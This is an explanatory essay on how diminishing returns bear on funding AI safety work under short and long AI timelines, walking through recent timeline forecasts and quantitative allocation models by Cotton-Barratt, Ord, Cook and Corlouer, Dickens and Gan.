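# Diminishing returns in AI safety work under short and long AI timelines

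## Short-timeline work, long-timeline work and what diminishing returns means

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. It includes technical research on the systems themselves, work on policy, and training people to do both. The value of this work depends partly on when AI will transform the world or automate its own research, which nobody knows. An AI timeline is an estimate of that date, best given as a probability distribution. Short-timeline work is safety work meant to be useful if the date is about two to four years away. Long-timeline work, such as basic research or field-building (recruiting, training and connecting future researchers), needs about five years or more. Money spent on one can't be spent on the other, so funders want to know where extra money stops helping sooner.

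One side of the dispute holds that short-timeline work saturates quickly. If AI research is two years from automation, most of the people who can help already know the field, because newcomers must be recruited, trained and supervised before they produce anything useful. Extra money then goes toward competing for the same few experts. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It takes this view of the earliest date, arguing that talent would be the bottleneck and that projects able to use tens of billions of dollars would be hard to find. Later dates leave time for the field to grow. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, a movement whose members fund and staff much AI safety work, at 10 to 25% a year. Over ten years, 10% growth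 multiplies a yearly effort by 2.6, and 25% growth by more than nine.

The other side answers that long-timeline work also has limits. The field's growth compounds only if new researchers go on to train others, which takes mentors' time, places on training programmes and eventually university posts, none of which a grant can create quickly. A growing field also uses up its best opportunities. Forethought thinks funders should focus on 2035 rather than 2027, but acknowledges that by 2045 the safety community may struggle to find great ways to spend its money, either because the field is crowded or because the leading AI projects have moved to China, where the community would have less influence.

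### What falls under each heading

Short-timeline work includes writing a detailed plan for reducing risk with existing techniques, using a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger one, and, for an experienced policy adviser, taking a government job this year. People doing this work benefit from knowing what situation to prepare for. If automation comes by 2027, Forethought expects it to come from one of today's leading American companies, in a world that looks much like the present one.

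Forethought's examples of long-timeline work include outreach to high school and college students, support for candidates for state office who may hold national office years later, and developing a safety research community in China. Basic research is also long-timeline work, but the newsletter Multiplier points out that researchers aiming at a distant date have to guess the conditions under which people will then be building AI, and their guess may be badly off.

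Some work is useful under both short and long timelines. Experiments on current models train the people who run them, and Forethought notes that those people can turn to other problems if AI takes longer than expected. Tools for automating safety research are another example. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes one in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). His software gets current models to complete straightforward pieces of safety projects that would take an unaided person between a day and a few weeks. He wants to use the output now and to learn what will hinder further automation later. Because of such overlaps, a budget labelled "short-timeline" usually includes some field-building. But Forethought cautions against relying on this overlap, because some work for later dates has to begin now and delaying it has drawbacks.

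### The terms

Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of money or labour, given current spending. If V(x) is the good done by spending x dollars in a year, marginal value is the slope of the curve, V′(x). Returns diminish when this slope falls as spending rises (V″(x) < 0). The total still grows, but each addition is smaller than the last. This happens partly because sensible funders pick the best projects first, and partly because newly funded work has to share whatever is in short supply with existing work.

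Saturation is the point at which more of one input adds almost nothing because another input is fixed. In a hypothetical training programme with ten mentors who can each supervise three people, the thirtieth stipend still produces a trained researcher, but the thirty-first produces almost nothing, however good the applicant, until the programme finds another mentor.

Absorptive capacity is how much extra money a field can turn into useful work within a given period. A field might be unable to spend a billion dollars well by next December but have no trouble spending it over a decade. Within three years, for example, some of a training programme's graduates may become mentors, and the programme can then use twice the money. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions before the end of 2027. That is a doubt about absorptive capacity, and it could be right even if many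 problems remain unsolved. AI labour could ease this limit. If progress is slow enough to leave a period in which human-level AI researchers exist and people can control them, a funder could pay for as many copies as the budget allows without recruiting or training anyone. Forethought thinks such a period is more likely on longer timelines.

Cumulative effort is all the relevant work done on a problem by the time its solution is needed. Suppose a field spends a steady $100 million a year. The total will be $200 million if the deadline is two years away and $1 billion if it is ten years away. An extra $10 million adds 5% to the smaller total and 1% to the larger one. If value depends on the total, for instance on its logarithm, the extra money is worth more when the deadline is near.

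This points in the opposite direction from the argument about scarce experts. A near deadline means that little total work will be done before it, which raises the value of additional work. It also means that this year's extra money must be spent on a fixed supply of people, which lowers that value. People talk past each other here because both effects can occur in the same field in the same year, and establishing one does not refute the other.

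### Three meanings of "faster"

The claim that one kind of work loses marginal value faster than another may be about steepness, meaning how far marginal value drops for each extra dollar spent this year. Steepness can look different if spending is measured in doublings instead of dollars. Ten million dollars doubles a field that spends ten million but adds 1% to a field that spends a billion, so marginal value in a small field can fall very steeply per dollar but at an ordinary rate per doubling.

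It may instead be a claim about position, meaning how far along its own curve each kind of work already is. Two kinds of work could have identical curves, with one far into the flat part because it has received twenty times as much money. A funder who finds that new grants for short-timeline projects achieve little has learned something about position. To measure steepness, the funder would also need to know what earlier grants achieved.

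Or the speaker may mean that one kind of work has the higher marginal value now. A donor needs to know this, because work whose returns fall faster can still be the better use of the next dollar. Suppose the first extra million dollars for short-timeline work does 10 units of good and the second does 5, while the first extra million for long-timeline work does 3 and the second does 2. The value of short-timeline work falls faster, by a half against a third, but it is still the better use of both millions, since 5 is more than 3. If its value halves again, a third million would do only 2.5 units of good there, less than the 3 it would do in long-timeline work. The rate of decline therefore affects when the donor should switch, but doesn't determine which work to fund first.

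That example doesn't account for when automation arrives. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean a strategy's expected impact if a particular timeline turns out to be true, and a funder has to multiply leverage by the probability of that timeline. Ten units of good that depend on automation arriving by 2028 count as 2.5 if the probability is 25% and as 1 if it is 10%, and reasonable people's estimates differ by more than that.

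### How far the forecasts disagree

In spring 2026 Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at about 26%, up from around 15% earlier. By full automation he means that firing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5%. He gave 30% by the same date, and a median of early 2031, for a slightly weaker milestone, at which a company would do better to fire its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. He warns that his guesses shift when he thinks about them further. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI system can train a more powerful successor with no human involved by the end of 2028 at 60%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

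The philosopher Toby Ord spreads his estimate much more widely, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He is forecasting the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Because of this uncertainty, Ord argues for a mixed portfolio of work, while Greenblatt thinks most people should still concentrate on short timelines.

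*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted in April and May, gives a still later date. The median expert named 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, named 2047. These dates assume that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding. It requires a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone could accept 2050 for such a system and still expect AI research to be automated much earlier, so Greenblatt and the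 panel differ partly because they are forecasting different things.

The shortest forecasts became shorter again on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. In August their group, the AI Futures Project, had reported in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its timelines had become only slightly shorter, and its most bullish member had given even odds of reaching this milestone before 2029. The largest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The forecast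 therefore relies heavily on an uncertain estimate, since METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from the evidence. He reports that the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than such forecasts implied. He uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published equally detailed figures, so he and the AI Futures group are largely looking at different companies. There is also reason to move the panel's late dates somewhat earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts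 underestimated it less. However, a short record on near-term progress is weak evidence about 2050. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, traces the remaining disagreement to unsettled questions, including whether training on easily checked tasks such as coding also improves performance on messy ones, and whether a shortage of computing power would hold back automated researchers.

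The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and Greenblatt's forecasts mostly exclude aggressive policies to slow it. A slowdown would add years in which safety work accumulates.

An example in Multiplier shows how much this spread can matter to one decision. Someone could begin a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027 that would make them 40% more effective in each year of work until the end of 2036. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, five years of work at 1.4 times the impact would equal seven years without the degree. But the important decisions about AI will not all fall on one date. Greenblatt has endorsed a rough split of 15% of their importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. The student would then give up 15 points and gain 40% of 45, or 18 points, so the degree would be the better choice.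 Multiplier then counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work from 2029 to 2036, on the grounds that the problem is more neglected now and easier to target. It counts work after 2036 a third as heavily as work from 2029 to 2036. This raises the share before 2029 to 44%, so the student would give up 44 points to gain about 17, and the degree would be much the worse choice. The result depends on these weights, which Multiplier concedes may be totally wrong.

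## Models based on the total effort a problem will receive

Multiplier gives threefold weight to work before 2029, partly because of neglectedness. How much neglectedness should count depends on how quickly the value of additional work falls as the total grows. Cotton-Barratt (2015) tried to quantify this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre. The report compares safety work aimed at AI that arrives soon with work aimed at AI that arrives later, based on the cumulative effort each would receive. It assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of that effort.

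### Why an extra unit of effort is worth about 1/x

The logarithm in these models comes from uncertainty about how hard a problem is. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes that a problem is solved once the effort spent on it reaches a threshold, D. Experience gives a fair estimate of D for a familiar task such as proofreading a long book. But even experts may not know D to within a factor of ten for building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. As a rough test, the Project counts a problem as this uncertain if no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

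Someone that ignorant has little reason to think D lies between $10 million and $100 million rather than between $100 million and $1 billion. The simplest response is to give every tenfold range the same probability, which spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of D. Let a be the lowest plausible difficulty, b the highest, and x the total effort that people put in. The chance that x is enough equals the share of the logarithmic range that x has covered:

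P(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

Since ln(x/a) is ln x minus a constant, and the slope of ln x is 1/x, the chance that one more unit of effort makes the difference is:

P′(x) = 1 / (x × ln(b/a))

The term ln(b/a) is fixed for a given problem, so marginal value is proportional to 1/x.

Suppose a is $10 million and b is $100 billion, a range of four tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase in total spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds 7.5, wherever in the range it starts. An extra million dollars adds 0.54 points when the total is $20 million but only 0.054 when the total is $200 million.

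After a period of failure, the chance of success per additional dollar is still proportional to 1/x, but the constant is larger. If a field has spent $100 million without success and would have recognised a solution, then D must be higher than $100 million, and all the probability moves into the remaining three quarters of the range. The next million dollars' chance of success rises from 0.11% to 0.14%.

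The constant also matters fairly little. If the difficulty of one problem could lie anywhere across six orders of magnitude and that of another across three, their constants differ by a factor of only 2, so Cotton-Barratt leaves them out of his simpler models. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) similarly argues that few problems people seriously consider working on are ten times less tractable than a typical one. If a typical problem has a 10% chance of being solved by a doubling of resources, one that is ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%.

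AI safety is a field of many problems rather than a single problem that is either solved or unsolved, but in an essay on research fields, Cotton-Barratt finds roughly logarithmic returns there too. Suppose a field has about as many problems of difficulty 10 as of difficulty 1, and about as many again of difficulty 100, and that harder problems are no more valuable. Clearing each batch then takes ten times as much effort as the last and brings about the same benefit. The approximation can be loose. In one of his spreadsheet examples, researchers work in parallel on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Doubling their total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cuts the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, where logarithmic returns would cut it by 2. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9.

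Some historical evidence supports logarithmic returns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested this on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*. The logarithmic law held except in each discipline's early phase, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. The test compares first-rate contributors with all contributors, and Cotton-Barratt doubts that this is a good proxy for progress.

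People who know something about a problem should not use this prior. One commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a COVID vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on a vaccine when the virus emerged, but going from $1 million to $2 million would not have got one to billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. Below some minimum level of spending, extra money has almost no value, although 1/x is largest there. If making AI safe also takes some minimum amount of work, a very near deadline might be hopeless because so little work will be done before it.

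### Two models of AI soon and AI later

Cotton-Barratt calls the safety problem S if human-level AI first arrives within 20 years, and L if it arrives 20 to 70 years away. He was writing in 2015, so S covers arrival by 2035. That window is much wider than what people call short timelines today, and it includes 2035, which Forethought now treats as medium. When a reader of his announcement, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what work on S would look like, he suggested studying the most likely designs for AI, developing ways to contain it and collecting good data on human values, though he added that all of these could turn out to be useless.

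His direct-work model assumes that extra work today has no effect on how much work other people do. For either problem X, it uses these quantities:

- p(X) is the probability that people will face X.
- m(X) is the probability that one extra unit of work on X solves it.
- v(X) is the expected value of that extra unit, equal to p(X) × m(X).
- r(X) is the total relevant work that X will have received by its deadline, if X is the problem people turn out to face.
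- n(X) is the relevance of a unit of work done now, compared with work done when AI is nearly here and people can see what they need.

Logarithmic returns make m(X) proportional to n(X)/r(X), so the value of work on AI soon relative to work on AI later is:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The model divides by all the work that will be done before the deadline, not just the work done so far, because extra work matters only if it changes whether the problem is solved in time. If a field will reach 1,000 units anyway, one extra unit today raises the total to 1,001, which changes the outcome only if the problem needs more than 1,000 units and no more than 1,001. If AI arrives in 2035, work that only brings the solution forward from 2033 to 2032 has no value in this model.

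For most research, getting a solution sooner is valuable in itself. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, values an extra dollar spent on such a problem at kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is spending to date and k is a constant for tractability. He points out that this formula matches the informal criteria of scale, neglectedness and tractability that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours use to choose causes. The 1/z factor represents neglectedness, and it becomes 1/r in the direct-work model because of the deadline.

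Cotton-Barratt considers it inaccurate to assume that today's work has no effect on later work, so his growth model goes to the other extreme. Let h(X) be all the work done on X up to now. One more unit raises that total by a fraction 1/h(X). If a field's growth feeds on itself, because existing work attracts new people, the total will still be higher by the same fraction when the deadline comes. Under logarithmic returns a 1% increase is worth the same whether the final total is small or enormous, so r(X) drops out and the comparison becomes:

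v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The numbers came from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people estimated the ratio of probabilities after discussing it. The other ratios have five estimates each, made without discussion.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L), probability | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L), relevance of work done now | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
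| r(L)/r(S), total work by the deadline | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S), work done so far | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on AI soon is worth about three times as much as one on AI later, even though AI later is four to five times as likely. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on AI later about one and a half times as valuable as work on AI soon.

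Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in different directions and thinks the truth lies between them. He tentatively concludes that the field should give more attention to scenarios where AI arrives soon. He also concludes that work on scenarios where AI arrives later is useful mainly for the further work it attracts. This fits Ord's 2014 argument that if AI is far off, growth and course-setting should come first and direct research later.

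The formulas have lasted better than the estimates, which are a handful of guesses from colleagues at one institute and differ widely. Multiplying the lowest estimate of each ratio in the direct-work model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Probably nobody believed all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt says that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion.

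The neglectedness argument depends on the ratio of total work, which may be well below 10 for nearer dates. If a field's yearly effort grows at a constant rate, its cumulative effort grows at that rate too. At the 10 to 25% a year that Forethought gives for the past growth of the effective altruism community, the total by the end of 2035 would be between 2.1 and 6 times the total by the end of 2027. If work for the two dates is equally relevant, work for 2027 is worth more in the direct-work model as long as 2027 is at least 17% as likely as 2035 with 25% growth, or at least 47% as likely with 10% growth. Safety research may be growing faster than the community, which would strengthen the case for 2027.

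Uncertainty about the field's future growth makes long-timeline work more valuable than the field's average expected size would suggest. Cotton-Barratt notes that the models should use the average of 1/r, not 1 divided by the average of r. If a field has even odds of accumulating 10 units or 1,000 units before a late deadline, its average total is 505, but its average 1/r is the same as that of a field certain to reach about 20 units. Almost all the value of extra work comes from the possibility that the field stays small. Someone who thinks interest in AI safety might collapse in the 2030s should therefore not dismiss long-timeline work by assuming that plenty will have been done by then.

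### What happens if returns fall more slowly

Cotton-Barratt warns in his appendix that his results depend considerably on the logarithmic assumption. He does not publish results under a different assumption, so the figures in this subsection are recalculations from his medians, not his own findings.

Suppose that the chance of success rises with the square root of total effort x, as Wagner-Döbler's data suggest for young disciplines, and that the same curve applies to both problems. Marginal value is then proportional to 1/√x, so ten times as much work lowers it by a factor of √10, or about 3.16, instead of 10. The direct-work ratio becomes 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.16 = 1.04, and the preference for AI soon almost disappears.

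More generally, if marginal value is proportional to 1/x^β, the two kinds of work are equally valuable when β is about 0.48. Above that, work on AI arriving soon is more valuable. If returns did not diminish, β would be zero, the tenfold difference in effort would not matter, and the ratio would be 0.22 × 1.5 = 0.33. So to justify favoring the nearer deadline, one has to show both that fewer people will have worked on it and that returns fall steeply enough for this to outweigh its lower probability.

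The growth model shifts the balance further towards work on AI later. Under square-root returns, a 1% increase is worth more when the final total is larger, and the final total for AI later is ten times as large. The ratio drops from 0.66 to about 0.21, so work on AI later is nearly five times as valuable as work on AI soon.

AI safety was a young field in 2015, which is a reason to take the square-root version seriously for Cotton-Barratt's own comparison. That reason is weaker now that the field is larger. But nobody has a good measure of progress in AI safety to fit a curve to, and even with a good measure, two curves this similar in shape would be hard to tell apart.

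### Five hundred people and two deadlines

The models compare single extra units of work, but the same reasoning can be used to allocate a whole workforce. Suppose that only 500 people will ever work on AI safety, and that AI will arrive in exactly 10 or exactly 20 years, with equal odds. A planner wants each possibility to receive the same total labour.

Splitting the group in half does not give the two deadlines equal total effort. Over the first decade, each half contributes 2,500 person-years. If AI has not arrived by then, all 500 people spend the second decade on the later deadline, adding another 5,000. The later deadline therefore receives 7,500 person-years and the earlier one 2,500. Each deadline receives 5,000 only if everyone spends the entire first decade on the earlier one.

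Equal labour might look like an arbitrary goal, but with even odds and logarithmic returns it is also the best allocation. Let E be the person-years that go to the earlier deadline and p its probability. The later deadline gets the other 10,000 − E. The planner should shift people until an extra person-year is worth the same in both places:

p/E = (1 − p)/(10,000 − E)

The solution is E = 10,000p. If the two deadlines are equally likely, E is 5,000 person-years, which is all of the group's work in the first decade. If the earlier deadline has a 25% chance, E is 2,500 person-years, so half the group should work on it at present. If it has a 10% chance, a fifth of the group should. The share of present effort that goes to the earlier deadline is twice its probability because people can still work on the later deadline after the earlier one has passed.

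Workforce growth strengthens the case for working on the earlier deadline. If the workforce triples for the second decade, the later deadline will receive 15,000 person-years from that decade alone, more than the earlier one could receive even if everyone worked on it. The case is weaker if returns follow a square-root curve. With a constant workforce and a 25% chance of the earlier deadline, the best allocation to it then falls from 2,500 person-years to 1,000.

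The example also assumes that no work for the later deadline has to start early. A professor who will train a generation of researchers by year 20 may need to begin in year 2, and the 5,000 person-years of the second decade cannot make up for a late start. The example also leaves out that much of the work on the earlier deadline would help with the later one, so concentrating on the earlier deadline sacrifices less than the arithmetic implies.

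### Effort that cannot arrive before the deadline

All of these calculations assume that someone can add a unit of effort. This is reasonable for a researcher choosing between two projects, since she can do the work herself right away, but less reasonable for a donor, who needs other people to turn money into research. In his 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt assumes that research can move freely from one year to another, but he acknowledges that this often fails because labour is less flexible than money.

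A small change to the direct-work model shows how much this could matter. Let u(X) be the fraction of an extra dollar that becomes useful work on X before the deadline. The ratio for donations is then the direct-work ratio multiplied by u(S)/u(L). With a direct-work ratio of 3.3, money for AI soon remains the better choice as long as u(S) is at least about 30% of u(L). If nine tenths of the money for AI soon went on bidding for people already working on it, while all the money for AI later paid for new work, the ratio would be 0.33. With the square-root figure of 1.04, almost any disadvantage in u for AI soon would reverse the preference.

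In these terms, the neglectedness argument is about r and the saturation argument is about u. Both may be small when the deadline is near, often because few people have entered the field, which also leaves few people to hire. Another commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* looked into adapting to extreme heat as a cause for donors. By the 1/x rule, the first dollar there should have been extremely valuable, but the commenter could not find a single organisation working on the problem to donate to.

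A more recent model, from Gan (2026) in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, limits how quickly safety research can reduce danger. It considers a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit how long safety measures delay AI development. In Gan's numerical scenario, the most advanced system would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. Even if a lab puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months. Development may last no more than 30 months, so if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

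Gan's figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and he says that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger. But in his scenario, a lab that starts 12 months before the deadline cannot finish, even with everything it has devoted to safety. Cotton-Barratt's models have no such limit, and his formula would still assign a high value to extra work at that point because so little was done before. Whether real safety work has such limits depends on how quickly a field can take on people and put them to use.

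## Models with growth, training delays and limited capacity

Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model represents timing with a single ratio, the relevance of work done now. Other models treat timing in more detail, accounting for the field growing, old research becoming less useful, and money buying less when a funder spends it in a hurry.

### Ord's five effects

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, describes five reasons why an hour of work may be worth more in one year than in another. Only nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will matter, favours waiting. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. At the time, the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, and Ord thought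 specific research might easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later. Nearsightedness therefore favours work aimed at short timelines, because its conditions are easier to foresee.

Course setting, self-improvement and growth all favour acting early. Course setting means discovering that the field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it. Self-improvement means lasting gains in ability that take little effort to maintain, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. Growth means using labour now to have more labour later, and Ord thought an hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. These benefits take years to build up, so they strengthen the case for long-timeline work but matter little to someone who expects AI in 2028. Growth also levels off once the easiest people to reach have joined, and Ord warned that growing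 too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

The fifth effect, serial depth, arises because some research has stages that must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. This is a reason to start now if the deadline is distant, but if it is near, extra people help less because they can't all work on the next stage at once. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others, and the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

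In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) estimates how much the possibility of transformative AI arriving soon should count against slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an impact, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it will remain their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. The discount depends heavily on the forecast. One commenter gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated within five years, which would leave the same book with half its expected value.

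### How Cook and Corlouer's model works

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, wrote equations that cover several of the same effects. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety, about $4 billion at the start. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to save. The aim is to maximise:

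U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The last term discounts later success by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might make the work pointless. p(t) represents the AI timeline and determines how much each year's preparedness counts. For example, a funder who thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2030 gets little from being well prepared in 2045.

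If x is yearly spending on research, the stock of useful research, R, changes at the rate:

R′ = x^0.3 × R^α − 0.03R

The exponent 0.3 represents diminishing returns within a year. Doubling this year's spending produces 23% more research, and the marginal value of a dollar falls by 38%. The exponent for influence is 0.2, so doubling that spending produces only 15% more.

These exponents don't depend on the deadline, so in this model the returns to yearly spending are equally steep for short-timeline and long-timeline work. A near deadline reduces the amount of research because the same money is spent over fewer years. If we leave out interest and decay and set α to zero, a fixed sum spread evenly over ten years produces 5^0.7, or about 3.1, times as much research as the same sum spread evenly over two.

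The last term in the equation makes research lose 3% of its usefulness each year, so about 74% remains after ten years. Influence decays by 25% a year, which leaves 8% after ten years. Cook, who chose the inputs, guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. That implies decay of 4 to 16% a year over 28 years, which is faster than the 3% in the model. Influence also becomes more expensive as companies and governments compete for it. Cook guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015 and would eventually buy 2% as much.

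Research and influence combine into "preparedness", and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. This differs from Cotton-Barratt's logarithm, which is steepest at the start. On the S-curve, a small increase in preparedness raises the chance of success about six and a half times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 4%. A badly unprepared field can therefore have increasing returns for a while.

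Cook and Corlouer also varied the starting budget. The discounted chance of success was about 9% with $400 million, 32% with the original $4 billion, and 67% with $40 billion. Returns per dollar fell steeply, from about 6 percentage points per billion dollars in the first tenfold increase to about 1 in the second, although the second increase added more in total.

### What the model recommended

The table gives the average share of capital that Cook and Corlouer's funder should spend each year up to 2030. The gain is the proportional increase in the discounted chance of success compared with spending a constant 4% a year. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean that AGI arriving immediately would have a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of going well, respectively. Preparedness also helps more in the easier cases.

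| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25%, gain 38% | 18%, gain 18% | 15%, gain 12% |
| Medium | 30%, gain 39% | 12%, gain 15% | 10%, gain 12% |
| Hard | 35%, gain 12% | 8%, gain 6% | 5%, gain 2% |

They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% a year. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, for example, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, about 2.6% of the capital they assumed it would devote to the problem. They concluded that funders should collectively spend at least 5% a year and in some cases up to 35%.

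Cook and Corlouer estimate that the best spending schedule raises the chance of success by 5 to 15% relative to spending only the investment returns, and by 15 to 50% relative to a naive projection of the community's spending. The second range looks high, since six of the nine gains in the table are below 15%, although they describe those figures as lower bounds. A 15% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%.

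The high rates also depend on treating the inputs as known. Cook later drew nearly all of them at random from ranges he found plausible and looked for a schedule that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4 to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best schedule was about 8% before and 6% after. He used few samples. This version also let the funder hold some money back for the final months before AGI, which probably lowered the rates.

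A second model by Cook and Corlouer is closer to the choice between field-building and direct work. The funder has a stock of resources that grow, such as people, skills and trust, and can use some of it each year for work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. If the median date for AGI is 2030, the funder should use 5 to 10% of the stock each year. If it is 2040 or 2050, the funder should use no more than about 3% a year at first and let the rest grow. This supports Ord's advice to build first and do direct work later, but Cook and Corlouer assume that the stock initially grows by 40% a year, which makes waiting very attractive.

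Their inputs date from October 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune was $17 billion of the $32.3 billion they attributed to the effective altruism community, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. In their model, halving the starting budget lowers the discounted chance of success from 32% to 22%. The median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was then 2040. The model treats safety research and AI capabilities as independent, so AI doesn't speed up the research. Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each of the roughly 40 adjustable inputs, but "sometimes no more". The recommended rates are therefore poor guides for a funder in late 2026, though the equations still show how a deadline and diminishing returns interact.

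In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) calculated that a funder who moves from near certainty in a medium timeline to near certainty in a short one, and changes the spending schedule to match, gains 40%. Moving the other way gains 20%. Cook adds that someone newly convinced of short timelines faces less severe diminishing returns because, in their view, everyone else is spending too slowly. This is a claim about position on the curve discussed earlier, and it stops being true if other funders change their minds too.

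### Why Dickens's rates were lower

A year earlier, Dickens (2021), in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also found that donors should spend faster if AGI is nearer. In his model, donors with a median AGI date of 2050 should spend at most about 3% of their capital a year. If the median is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2% a year if AGI still hasn't arrived. Cook and Corlouer's rates for a 2030 median, eight years away when they wrote, were five to seven times as high.

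Much of the gap probably comes from how the two models value leftover money. In Dickens's model, if AGI turns out to be friendly, donors get utility equal to the logarithm of their remaining capital. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder cares only about success, so unspent money has no value. An earlier draft of Dickens's model also gave leftover money no value. In that version, the optimal spending was a much larger share each decade, and under some conditions it was optimal to spend everything at once.

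The best spending rate also depends on how fast investments grow. Cook and Corlouer assumed that capital was growing at 20% a year, slowing towards 8.5%. At 20% growth, a funder can spend 15% a year and its capital will still increase. Dickens generally assumes a real return of about 5%, at which spending 15% a year would halve the capital in six or seven years. When Cook and Corlouer tried slower growth, the best spending rate fell but stayed above what funders were then spending.

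The models also differ in how they treat rapid spending. In Dickens's model, donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so waiting and then spending a large sum at once carries no penalty. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the exponents make a late rush expensive and the price of influence rises, both of which are reasons to spend something every year. These differences come from assumptions about donors' other goals, their investments and how easily money becomes research, not from evidence about how quickly safety research saturates.

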